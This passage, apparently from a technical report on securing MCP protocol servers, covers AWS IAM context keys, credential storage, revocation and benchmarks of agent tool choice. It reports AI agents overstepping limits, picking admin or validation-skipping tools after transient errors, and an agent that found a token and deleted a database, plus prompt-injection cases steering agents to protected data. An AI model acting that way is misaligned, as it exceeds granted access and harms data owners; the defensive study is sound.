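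A third context key, `aws:IsMcpServiceAction`, is easy to confuse with the other two. It is true only while a managed server authorises one of its own actions, not when the server calls another AWS service. A rule that used this key to block file deletion would never apply, because deletion is an action of the storage service.

### A rule for agents that locked people out

In March 2026, AWS published a sample policy that was supposed to allow work on EKS through the EKS server but not through the general AWS MCP Server. It denied every EKS action unless `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` equalled `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

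The problem arises when a request has no such key. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives the general rule that when a key is missing, a condition requiring a match is false and a condition requiring that a value *not* match is true.

A direct call to EKS doesn't include `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`. The March policy treats the missing value as different from the EKS server's name, so it denies the request. This blocks everyone with the policy from working on EKS directly through the web console, the command line or automated deployment scripts. Another policy can't restore access, because an explicit deny overrides any allow.

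The version that AWS published in April adds a second test to the same condition:

```json
"Condition": {
  "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" },
  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

Both tests must now be true for the denial to apply:

| Route of the EKS request | Is the server name different? | Did it come through a managed server? | March version | April version |
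|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKS server | No | Yes | Not denied | Not denied |
| AWS MCP Server | Yes | Yes | Denied | Denied |
| Direct call by a person | Yes, because the key is missing | No | Denied | Not denied |

A request that isn't denied still needs an allow statement. In both versions, that statement covers only requests through the EKS server, so a person with no other policy can't call EKS directly. Under the April version, though, an ordinary allow statement elsewhere in the role lets a person do so.

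AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is present on direct calls. The key's reference entry gives its value as false on a direct call, but also lists the key as present when a managed server makes the request. The April post treats it as absent on direct calls. A denial that tests for `true` works in either case. A statement that tests for `false`, perhaps to let only direct calls write files, would fail if the key were absent. IAM's `BoolIfExists` operator avoids this problem by also accepting a missing key.

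Copying a sample policy can also widen access. AWS's sample policy for blocking deletion begins with a statement that allows listing and reading in all buckets, presumably to make the example complete. If an administrator attached the whole policy to the designer's role, the designer would have six pairs instead of two and could read customer backups on every route. Only the deny statement should be added to a role that already has its own permissions.

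### Limits that apply on every route

The two context keys identify requests that come through the managed servers, though AWS describes them as a way to tell the actions of AI systems from those of people. Requests that an agent makes by another route don't have the keys. AWS acknowledges this in its April post and concludes that the role's own permissions have to be acceptable however the agent reaches the platform.

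A denial of requests made through the managed protocol server, like a short tool list, doesn't reduce the agent's total access if the agent can also call AWS directly with the same role. The denial can still prevent an accident if the agent tries the server first and stops when AWS refuses.

A limit that holds on every route has to reduce *U*, the user's own permissions. AWS offers two ways to put a ceiling on it, and the developer can't lift either. A permission boundary is a policy that a security team attaches to a role to set the most the role can do. A service control policy sets the most that principals can do across an account or a group of accounts. If *P* contains the pairs that the role's own policies allow, *B* those within its boundary and *O* those within the organisation's ceiling, then:

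*U* = *P* ∩ *B* ∩ *O*

A boundary that permits only listing and deleting in build-temp reduces the developer's twelve pairs to two on every route. Because such a boundary would also restrict the developer, AWS recommends boundaries mainly for separate agent roles. It also suggests tagging these roles, for example with `Usage` set to `Agent`, so a central team can find any that still lack a boundary.

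The developer still has to choose the agent's role in the settings file. AWS's proxy can also hold several profiles, each with its own credentials. According to AWS, the proxy then adds an optional `aws_profile` parameter to the main tools, and the agent can choose a profile for each call. If the developer configures a two-pair agent role alongside the ordinary twelve-pair role, the agent can use all twelve pairs, so the narrower role doesn't limit it.

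The behaviour that made the March policy a mistake is useful on a role that only agents use. An administrator can deny storage actions under that role unless `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` names the AWS MCP Server. AWS then refuses storage requests made from a shell with the role's credentials, because those requests lack the key. Other denials can limit what the agent may do through the server. The developer works under a different role and is unaffected, but the agent must still have no access to the developer's own credentials.

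Another option is to remove the shell, which AWS recommends for agents that need to work with AWS only through protocol servers. This suits an agent that answers questions about cloud costs much better than a coding agent, which needs a shell to run tests and build software.

### Denials for a whole organisation

A service control policy can also test the context keys. A company can block AWS operations through every managed server, in all the accounts the policy covers, with one statement that denies all actions when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. Agents can still search AWS's documentation through the AWS MCP Server, since that doesn't require credentials.

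Such a ban doesn't affect shell commands. It also doesn't affect a protocol server that the developer installs on a laptop, because that server's requests don't carry the keys. Some developers may respond by switching to these routes, where AWS can't automatically mark an agent's requests. A narrower ban, such as one on deletion outside build-temp, gives them less reason to leave the managed server.

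Companies can also set limits on resources rather than on callers, using a resource control policy. This policy sets the maximum permissions anyone can have on the resources in an account, including callers from outside the organisation. AWS advises customers to check first that the service supports the MCP context keys in these policies.

Google's deny policies can likewise cover a single project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation. One sample policy blocks tool calls by all users. As on AWS, direct calls still work.

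### Session tags for self-managed servers

A company that runs its own protocol server can use AWS session tags, which work much like AWS's context keys. The company changes the server to obtain temporary credentials for a role and attach a tag to them, such as `AccessType` with the value `AI`. The tag stays on those credentials until they expire, and policies can check it through the key `aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType`.

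If the role allows all twelve pairs and a policy denies deletion to sessions with this tag, the agent can use nine pairs through the server, the same number as under the equivalent rule for managed servers. Tags can also carry details that AWS's keys don't, such as the name of a company's own server or the system the agent runs on. The request for temporary credentials can also include a session policy that directly limits those credentials.

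Session tags are less trustworthy than AWS's context keys because the server's code sets them. AWS adds its keys on machines that customers can't alter, but a developer can edit a local server, install a copy without the tagging code, or configure it to use an untagged credential. An attacker who takes over the server can do the same. A company with several copies of a server may also forget to update one.

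The denial doesn't apply when the tag is missing, because its condition requires a match with `AI` and, under AWS's rule for missing keys, an untagged request doesn't match. The storage service then applies the role without the denial, so the agent has twelve pairs again and no error alerts the company.

A company can reduce this risk by running the server on machines that its developers can't change, and by giving the server's role few permissions. If the role allows only the two pairs for the clean-up, the agent can't access customer backups even when a tag is missing.

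### Controls in the Azure and GitHub servers

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server and GitHub's MCP server, as released in 2025, put more of the agent-specific limits in the server's settings. The Azure server normally uses the user's existing Azure login, and Azure's role-based access control determines which operations that user may perform. When starting the server, the user can limit it to the tools for chosen services and turn on a read-only mode. In the storage example, loading only the storage tools would still give the agent all twelve pairs, and read-only mode would reduce them to six.

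These settings restrict *T*, the set of pairs that the server's tools can carry out, but anyone who can restart the server can remove the settings. An Azure role that covers only one storage container is a firmer limit, because Azure enforces it on every request from the identity that holds the role, whether or not the request goes through the server.

GitHub's server groups its tools into toolsets, such as those for issues, repositories or pull requests (proposed changes to code). Users can choose toolsets and switch on a read-only mode in both the local and remote versions. The token's permissions still apply, so these settings can't give the agent access to a repository that the token doesn't cover.

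GitHub also added a lockdown mode that addresses attacks like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated. In this mode, the server withholds issues and comments in public repositories when they come from people who don't have permission to change the code. The malicious issue in the demonstration came from someone without that permission, so the agent would not have received the instructions in it. The mode also hides genuine bug reports written by outsiders, which makes it a poor fit for an agent that sorts bug reports.

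## How should the credentials behind a protocol server be issued, stored and revoked?

A read-only mode limits what an agent can do through a protocol server, but it doesn't limit someone who copies the credential behind the server. If the developer's settings file contains a key that allows all twelve action-bucket pairs, a thief who reads the file can use the key for all twelve from another computer, without going through the agent or the server.

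### Where keys and tokens end up

| Credential | Usual place | Who can read it | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key or personal access token for a local server | A settings file, a `.env` file or an environment variable on the user's machine | Programs the user runs, including an agent's shell, and sometimes other users | Until someone revokes it, unless the service sets an expiry date |
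| Access token for a remote server | The client | The client and the server that receives it | Often 15 minutes to an hour |
| Refresh token | The client | The client and any program that can open its storage | As long as the authorisation server allows, usually much longer than an access token |
| Upstream token for the underlying service | The protocol server | The server's operator and anyone who takes over the server | As long as the underlying service allows |

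A personal access token is a key that a user creates by hand to authorise actions on behalf of their account. A `.env` file is a plain-text list of settings that a program loads at startup. The access-token lifetimes are typical values from Arcade.dev, a company that connects agents to other services.

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification requires clients and servers to store OAuth tokens securely. A local server usually does not use OAuth, so the safety of its key depends on the host and the user.

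Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reported in April 2025 that, on macOS, every user and program on the machine could read Claude Desktop's settings file, including any keys in it. Some users also pasted keys into the chat, and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved conversations in log files that any user or program could read. A community-built server for the design program Figma saved its token in a file that, on some machines, other users could also change. An attacker could replace the token with one for their own account, and the victim would then save private designs to the attacker's account.

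Two months later, *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), from the identity company Okta, reported the same file permissions in the default settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Visual Studio Code. It also noted that common password-stealing malware already searches the folders where these files are stored. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 33,185 different secrets in data from 6,943 machines compromised in one such attack, Shai-Hulud 2. Most of the machines were automated build systems, not personal computers.

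Safer options have appeared since. Atlassian's remote server accepts only OAuth, so the settings file needs no key. Auth0's local server logs the user in through a browser, stores the credential in the macOS keychain and removes it at sign-out. MCP now also lets a server pause a tool call and send the user to a browser page, where they can enter a password without the client or the model receiving it. But in 2026, GitGuardian found that popular setup guides still recommended putting keys directly into settings files.

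Developers can restrict the file's permissions themselves. This keeps out other users of the machine, but not programs that run under the developer's own account, such as a coding agent's shell.

Storing a key in a keychain or vault keeps it out of the settings file and its backups. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a script that fetches a key from the operating system's keychain and then starts the protocol server with the key in an environment variable. They wrote the script because they found no way for Claude Desktop to fetch the key itself. The key remains in the running server's environment, however. If the server runs in a container, anyone allowed to inspect the container can read the key there, as Winterford and colleagues showed with a GitHub token.

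### How common static keys are

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) surveyed more than 5,200 open-source repositories for Astrix Security, which sells protection for such credentials. It reports that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. It also reports that 79% of the API keys are passed through environment variables.

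These figures are rough because a language model labelled each repository from its README file, the introductory page for human readers, without examining the code or a running server. About 30% of the repositories didn't contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 servers. The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4%, so the true share of static credentials could be as high as 79% even if every other label is right. Skverer also doubts the accuracy of the model's 88% figure.

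The survey mainly concerns the credential a server uses at the underlying service. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of live remote servers use static keys, but that figure concerns the client's login to the protocol server, so it doesn't conflict with the survey.

Oliveira and Fiser, of the security company Trend Micro, collected the source code of 19,402 servers and found that 9,294 (48%) came with a recommendation to store secrets in a `.env` file. In public GitHub repositories, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 were still valid. Of the 2,117, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026).

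Few builders publish a secret in the server's own code. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry in August 2026, flagged 99 of 14,353 scanned servers (0.69%) for this. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 0.26%, or about 37 servers. This is compatible with the 48% because a server that requires users to save a key in a file has no key in its own source code. The key is on each user's machine, and scanners find it only if the user publishes the file.

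### How temporary credentials reduce twelve pairs to two

Better storage doesn't change what a stolen key can do. A server can instead obtain credentials that expire soon and cover only the current operation. On AWS it does so with `AssumeRole`, a request to act under a role for a limited time. For the clean-up, the process would run as follows:

1. The storage server starts with an identity of its own, such as a role that AWS attaches to the machine it runs on. This identity may assume a separate storage role but can't use the storage service itself.
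2. When the agent calls `delete_file`, the server sends an `AssumeRole` request with the storage role's name, a name for the session, a duration and a session policy.
3. AWS checks that the server may assume the role and returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token.
4. The server signs the deletion request with these values.
5. The storage service allows the request only if both the role's policy and the session policy allow it.
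6. The credentials stop working at the end of the session, even if nobody deletes them.

AWS sets role sessions to one hour by default and lets customers extend them to 12 hours. The session policy for the clean-up could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "FindOldBuilds",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::build-temp",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket"
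    },
    {
      "Sid": "DeleteOldBuilds",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::build-temp/*",
      "Action": "s3:DeleteObject"
    }
  ]
}
```

AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the rule for combining the two policies. The session gets the intersection, so a session policy can remove permissions but never add any. If *A* contains the pairs that the storage role allows and *Q* those that the session policy allows, then:

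*E* = *A* ∩ *Q* ∩ *T*

Suppose the storage role allows the same twelve pairs as the developer's role, and the server's tools accept any bucket name, so that *T* also contains all twelve:

| Session policy | Pairs in the session | Enough for the clean-up? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Yes |
| AWS's ready-made `ReadOnlyAccess` policy | 6 | No |
| List and delete in build-temp | 2 | Yes |
| List and delete in build-temp, and delete in a bucket outside the role | 2 | Yes |

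AWS recommends a separate session policy for every tool call. The credentials for `list_files` would then permit only listing, and those for `delete_file` only deleting.

The intersection doesn't include the permissions of whoever requested the session. According to AWS, the caller temporarily gives up its original permissions and receives those of the role. If the designer could assume the storage role without a session policy, they would have twelve pairs instead of two. A server that handles both people must identify which one is calling and choose the matching policy. For the designer, the policy would allow only listing and reading in app-assets.

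The session policy limits the agent only if the server takes the permitted bucket name from somewhere the model can't change. If the server copied the name from the agent's tool call, an instruction hidden in a file could make the agent ask for customer-backups, and the server would write a policy that allows it. An attacker who controls the server's code can also assume the role again without a session policy, so the role itself should allow no more than the server's jobs require.

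### Custom agents and ready-made assistants

An operator who writes the agent's code can add the `AssumeRole` request before each tool call. A company that manages its own protocol server can add the request there, so it can use session policies even if its employees connect through an assistant they can't modify.

With a ready-made assistant such as Claude Code and an off-the-shelf server, the developer can only choose a role in advance. AWS's example is an `mcp.json` file that names a profile called `agent-dev-role`. The profile can supply short-lived credentials, so the file doesn't have to contain a key, but the role's permissions stay the same for every task. If the role allows only listing and deleting in build-temp, the agent can't use it to update an image in app-assets. The developer then needs either a second role or one that covers both jobs, which gives the agent both sets of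 permissions all the time.

The developer can also pick a broader role, and a permission boundary helps only if that role has one.

AWS-managed servers fall between the two cases. Customers can't change the server's code, but a custom agent can first assume a role with a session policy, then connect to the server with the resulting credentials.

### Exchanging one token for another

`AssumeRole` replaces the caller's identity with the role's. If the storage service also needs to know that the request is for the developer, and accepts OAuth tokens, the server can use token exchange instead. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a server trades a token it has received for a new one that works at another service. MCP allows this because the server doesn't forward the original token.

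Suppose the storage API relies on the company's login service, as the protocol server does:

1. The protocol server receives the developer's token and checks that its audience is `storage-server`.
2. It sends that token to the login service as the `subject_token`, names the storage API as the target and requests `files:delete`. It also proves its own identity.
3. The login service validates the token and decides whether this server may act for the developer at the storage API.
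4. It returns a new token for the storage API. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.
5. The protocol server calls the storage API with the new token.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "developer",
  "aud": "storage-api",
  "scope": "files:delete",
  "act": { "sub": "storage-server" }
}
```

The `act` field names the party acting for the developer, an arrangement Jones and colleagues call delegation. Without the field, the exchange can produce impersonation, in which the storage API can't distinguish the server from the developer. With delegation, the API could refuse the server's deletions while still allowing the developer's own. The login service determines which kind of token to issue.

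The server should request a token for one target at a time. If it requests the scopes `files:list` and `files:delete` for both the storage API and a separate archive, the request covers every combination:

{`files:list`, `files:delete`} × {storage API, archive} = 4 permissions

A server that needed only to list in the archive and delete in storage would have asked for twice as much as necessary.

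It is also important that the server prove its identity in step 2, because the standard lets a login service accept exchanges from anyone, and a thief could then trade one stolen token for others. Exchange also requires that the target trust the login service and that the login service agree to issue the token. When the storage service belongs to an unrelated company, the developer usually has to log in there separately.

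### Workload identity instead of a stored secret

The protocol server in this exchange still has to prove its own identity, and many servers do that with a client secret in a settings file. Workload identity removes the need for that secret. The platform that runs a program, or workload, can confirm the program's identity and issue it temporary credentials, so nobody has to copy a key onto the machine. The role AWS attaches to a machine is a common example.

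*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes a more general version for agents. A provisioning system gathers facts about the program, such as where it runs and which software it contains. If these facts satisfy the company's policy, the system issues a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key and renews it before it expires. When the program must prove that it holds the key, a copied credential is useless without the key. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern because they establish no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

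These methods are not yet settled. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting programs log in to OAuth servers with credentials from SPIFFE, an established workload-identity standard. These credentials would replace the client secret in the token exchange. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

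At companies that host many agents, the person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to create credentials at the services it will use, according to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026). In practice, the agents end up sharing one credential, so the service can't tell which agent did what. Carleton proposes that an administrator at each service set up trust in the hosting platform once. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent, which the agent exchanges for an access token, so new agents don't need to be registered at the service. The draft is exploratory, with many sections unwritten, and doesn't cover agents acting for a person.

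Workload identity makes the platform's credential source a target for attackers. If a protocol server has a tool that fetches any web address, a caller might be able to use it to reach the machine's metadata service and take temporary credentials. Padilla suspected this weakness in a document-processing server. The stolen credentials would expire, but the attacker could fetch new ones for as long as the tool could reach the metadata service.

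### Brokers that keep keys away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to credentials, since a prompt injection could make it disclose them. Even a key kept out of the prompt can reach the model through a program's output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Zhang, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, because agent frameworks pass a program's printed output to the model. Skills aren't protocol servers, but a server could also expose a key by including it in the error text it returns.

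A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key for an agent. The agent gives the broker a request, and the broker adds the key, sends the request and returns the answer. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys in shell settings, `.env` files and configuration files that anyone on the machine could read. Now a small program beside each agent holds the keys, allows requests only to approved destinations, and limits their rate and size.

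Brokers differ in how much they let the agent request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that offers narrow actions through an MCP adapter. For the clean-up, such a broker could offer deletion in build-temp as the only action that changes data. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested their company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. They ran code in its sandbox with access to a GitHub connection and checked whether the code could use the credential and whether it could find it. The call to GitHub succeeded. The code found no credential in its environment, its own request headers or 12 common file locations. It also sent requests to three websites that return the headers they receive. No credential came back, so the broker hadn't attached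 it to those requests.

The researchers reported that all 16 checks passed. A second connection, to the FRED economic database, failed because the broker put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. They treated this as a functional fault and didn't count it against the security result. The test didn't cover redirects or hostile destinations, which might cause a broker to send a key to the wrong place.

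The same researchers scored each risk from 1 to 25, with and without the broker. The broker lowered the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are their own judgements, but the difference makes sense, because if the broker holds a key for all twelve pairs and forwards any storage request, the agent can still delete customer backups without seeing the key.

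At PocketOS, a broker would have kept the Railway token off the developer's disk, where the agent found it. But the agent could still have deleted the database through a broker that accepted any request to Railway. To prevent this, the broker would have had to allow only changes to web domains, which is what the company had created the token for.

### What revocation stops, and when

| What an administrator does | What stops | What can continue |
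|---|---|---|
| Removes a key from one settings file | That server's use of the key | Use of every other copy |
| Revokes the key at the service | All use of the key | Use of any other key the thief has |
| Revokes a refresh token | The issue of new access tokens | Use of access tokens already issued, until they expire |
| Revokes an AWS role's active sessions | All sessions begun before that moment | New sessions, and requests signed with long-term keys |
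| Denies one identity under an AWS role | That identity's sessions | Other people's sessions |
| Tells a hosting platform to stop vouching for an agent | The issue of new statements | Use of statements and tokens already issued |

Revoking a shared key is technically simple, but it breaks every program that uses the key, so the company first has to find those programs and give each a replacement. Many companies seem never to do this. More than 64% of the credentials that were valid in 2022 still worked when GitGuardian retested them in January 2026. Deleting the published file that contains a key doesn't help either, because the key can survive in backups and, as Zhang found with skills, in other people's copies of the repository.

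The opposite problem occurs when a service ties a key to an employee's account. If the company deletes the account when the employee leaves, it may also delete the key and so stop a nightly job that nobody knew was using that key.

An administrator can disable temporary AWS credentials before they expire. AWS evaluates permissions on every request, so policy changes also affect credentials it has already issued, although AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a change can take a few minutes to apply. An administrator can also follow AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* to deny access to all sessions that began before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it.

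If the developer and the designer both work through the storage role, this procedure interrupts both. The server can then assume the role again and continue. A thief who has taken the server's own identity can do the same, so the administrator must block that identity first. The denial also doesn't stop requests signed with a long-term key, because those requests have no session start time for the policy to test.

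An administrator can stop the designer's sessions alone only if the server recorded who each session was for. The server can record this by setting a source identity when it assumes the role. Nobody can change that value during the session, so the administrator can use it to deny every session that carries the designer's name. If the server used one name for everybody, the administrator would have to interrupt them all.

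Jones and colleagues note that a token exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the developer's original token may leave the storage token working. This matters if the storage token lasts 12 hours, but hardly at all if it expires after one minute.

In Carleton's proposal, a retired agent can keep access until its last statement and the token obtained with it have both expired, much as a departed employee can with an ID-JAG. Carleton lists the lack of a signal to end access sooner as an open problem.

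### Old services, extra parts and long tasks

A company can use short-lived credentials only where the underlying service supports them. Winterford and colleagues examined published plug-ins that connect security products to Microsoft Security Copilot and found that 75% supported API keys, 20% supported a username and password, and only 5% supported OAuth. For a service that accepts only keys, a company can still store the key in a broker, replace it regularly and create a separate key for each server. Separate keys take more work to manage, but they let an administrator revoke one server's access without interrupting the others.

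Each added component can also fail. A wrong session policy blocks legitimate work, and a broker that goes offline stops every agent that depends on it. The failed FRED connection exposed no key, but a developer with a deadline might react to such a failure by pasting the key back into a settings file. The extra work is justified for a server that can delete production data for many users, but a keychain may be enough for a single developer whose key can only read public data.

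Long tasks can outlast short-lived credentials. If the clean-up runs for eight hours with 15-minute sessions, the server has to obtain credentials at least 32 times. This is easy when the server has its own identity, but an agent that acts for the developer may need a refresh token to continue after the developer has gone home. Arcade.dev reports that some clients never requested refresh tokens or didn't use them, so a connection that worked during a demonstration failed the next morning. The July 2026 revision of MCP clarified how clients should request refresh tokens, partly because agents' tasks can run for a long time, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

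A refresh token also gives a thief lasting access, so the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires login services to rotate the refresh tokens of clients that can't keep a secret, which include most desktop programs. Each time such a client uses its refresh token, it receives a new one and the old one becomes invalid. If a thief and the client both hold the same token, whichever uses it second will be using an invalid token, which can alert the login service to the theft. Under MCP's guidance, login services also withhold refresh tokens from clients that don't advertise support for them. A malicious client can claim support, so the guidance allows further checks.

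The company could give the overnight clean-up job its own workload identity, limited to listing and deleting in build-temp, instead of using the developer's refresh token. The job could then renew its credentials all night, and revoking them would not affect the developer's other work.

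## Do agents choose the least powerful tool, and can access be fitted to each task?

An overnight job that can only list and delete files in build-temp has no wider access to misuse, but most agents hold more access than their current task needs. They also often have several tools that would complete the task. To remove an old build, for example, the developer's agent might call `delete_file` or an administrator's tool that can empty any bucket. If the platform allows both, how much harm a mistake can do depends on which tool the language model chooses.

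### Six tools that can all do the job

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this choice in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios in eight areas of work, such as databases, healthcare and infrastructure. In each scenario, the agent receives a request and six tools. Three are standard tools with modest permissions. The other three, called risk tools, have administrator rights, skip a check, expose too much data, affect too many users or systems, or make a permanent change where a temporary one would do. Each of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a risk tool.

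In one scenario, a user wants a higher request limit for an inventory service in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The standard tools can make this change, but Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, began with `admin_api_config_override`, which skips the usual validation, and reported success.

The researchers kept the tool descriptions neutral, without words such as "dangerous" or "recommended", so an agent had to infer a tool's power from what it does. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient for its task. Two people then reviewed the scenarios, with a third to settle disagreements, and discarded any in which a standard tool was insufficient or the difference in privilege was unclear.

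All the tools are simulated. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as an unavailable service, and the second call succeeds. Risk tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, so it can always finish by retrying the first tool it chose.

The benchmark's main measure is the Over-Privileged Tool Use Rate:

*OPUR* = (scenarios in which the agent calls a risk tool while a standard tool is still untried) ÷ (all scenarios)

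Six of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested exceeded 30%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. These are the rates for seven of the eleven:

| Model | All 544 scenarios | The 56 infrastructure scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 24.1% |
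| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 7.1% |

The infrastructure scenarios cover cloud services, software deployment, connected devices and security operations. The average rate across all eleven models was 34% in these scenarios, about the same as for media tasks (35%) and higher than in the other six areas (27% to 31%). Yang and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting makes powerful operations look legitimate, but they did not test this. Small differences mean little because there are only 56 scenarios, and Claude's 7.1% represents just four of them.

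### How temporary errors lead to wider access

GPT-5.2 began with a risk tool in only 5 scenarios. In 13 others it used a risk tool after trying one standard tool, and in 35 it did so after trying two. Errors therefore preceded 48 of its 53 over-privileged choices.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tests this effect directly by running the same scenarios on three small models with and without the errors. Without errors, Qwen3-8B called a risk tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With errors, it did so too early in 56.6%. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed, largely because it failed to use the tools properly.

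MCP clients normally pass errors from brief outages to the model, so a protocol server that retried the failed requests itself would give the model fewer reasons to look for a more powerful tool.

### Training models to prefer weaker tools

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from choosing more powerful tools than they need. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, another small model, the over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing the least powerful tool for harmless ones appear to be separate skills.

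The researchers then trained three small Qwen models to choose weaker tools. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples that compare the tools' permissions and distinguish a temporary error from a real inability to do the job, then practised on simulated tasks. The base reward was 1 for finishing with standard tools alone, 0.3 for trying all three standard tools before a risk tool, and −1 for using a risk tool sooner.

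After this training, Qwen3-8B's over-privilege rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for its reasoning version. On tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use, the models' scores were between 95.8% and 100.2% of their earlier levels. Prompting the untrained models to prefer minimal permissions also helped, but less so once errors began.

The practice tasks were new but followed the benchmark's pattern, in which a standard tool fails once and then works. The models may have partly learned that pattern, and real outages are less regular. The reward also treats a risk tool as acceptable once each standard tool has failed once, even though a second call to any of them would have worked.

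### What happens when agents can see a tool's privilege

A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson and colleagues labelled all 3,264 tools in ToolPrivBench with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. A risk tool's description might end with "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10". Nothing enforced these labels, so the agent could ignore them.

They tested eight models in 27,456 runs. The five main conditions were no added information, the labels, an instruction to use minimal permissions and retry at the same privilege level, the labels with the instruction, and irrelevant labels as a control. The table shows how often each model used a risk tool too early, and how often it finished without using one at all, which the researchers call safe completion:

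| Model | Too early: no help | Too early: labels | Too early: instruction | Too early: both | Safe completion: no help | Safe completion: labels | Safe completion: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
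| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The labels cut early use of risk tools most for Qwen3.5-397B, by 19.3 percentage points, or half. With the instruction added, its safe completion rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, the largest gain in the study. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction alone raised safe completion more than the labels and instruction together did, to 68.9% and 30.0% respectively.

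The control tested whether any extra text would have had the same effect, using labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time. These labels did not significantly reduce early use of risk tools in any model, and DeepSeek's rate rose by 12.1 points. Without labels, DeepSeek had ended about a third of the scenarios without calling any tool. The irrelevant labels made it call tools more often, including risk tools. The benefit of the real labels therefore came from the information about privilege.

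The labels did much less to stop agents from eventually using a risk tool. Qwen3.5-397B's attempts to publish one article show why:

- With no help, it tried one standard tool, received an error and turned to a risk tool.
- With labels, it tried all three standard tools once, received three errors and then used the same risk tool.
- With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

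The run with labels doesn't count towards the over-privilege rate, because the agent tried every standard tool before the risk tool. But the agent still used a powerful tool for no good reason. Across all scenarios, labels reduced this model's early escalation by 19.3 points and increased its late escalation by 15.1. A label shows which tool is weaker, but it doesn't advise the agent to retry a failed tool, as the instruction does.

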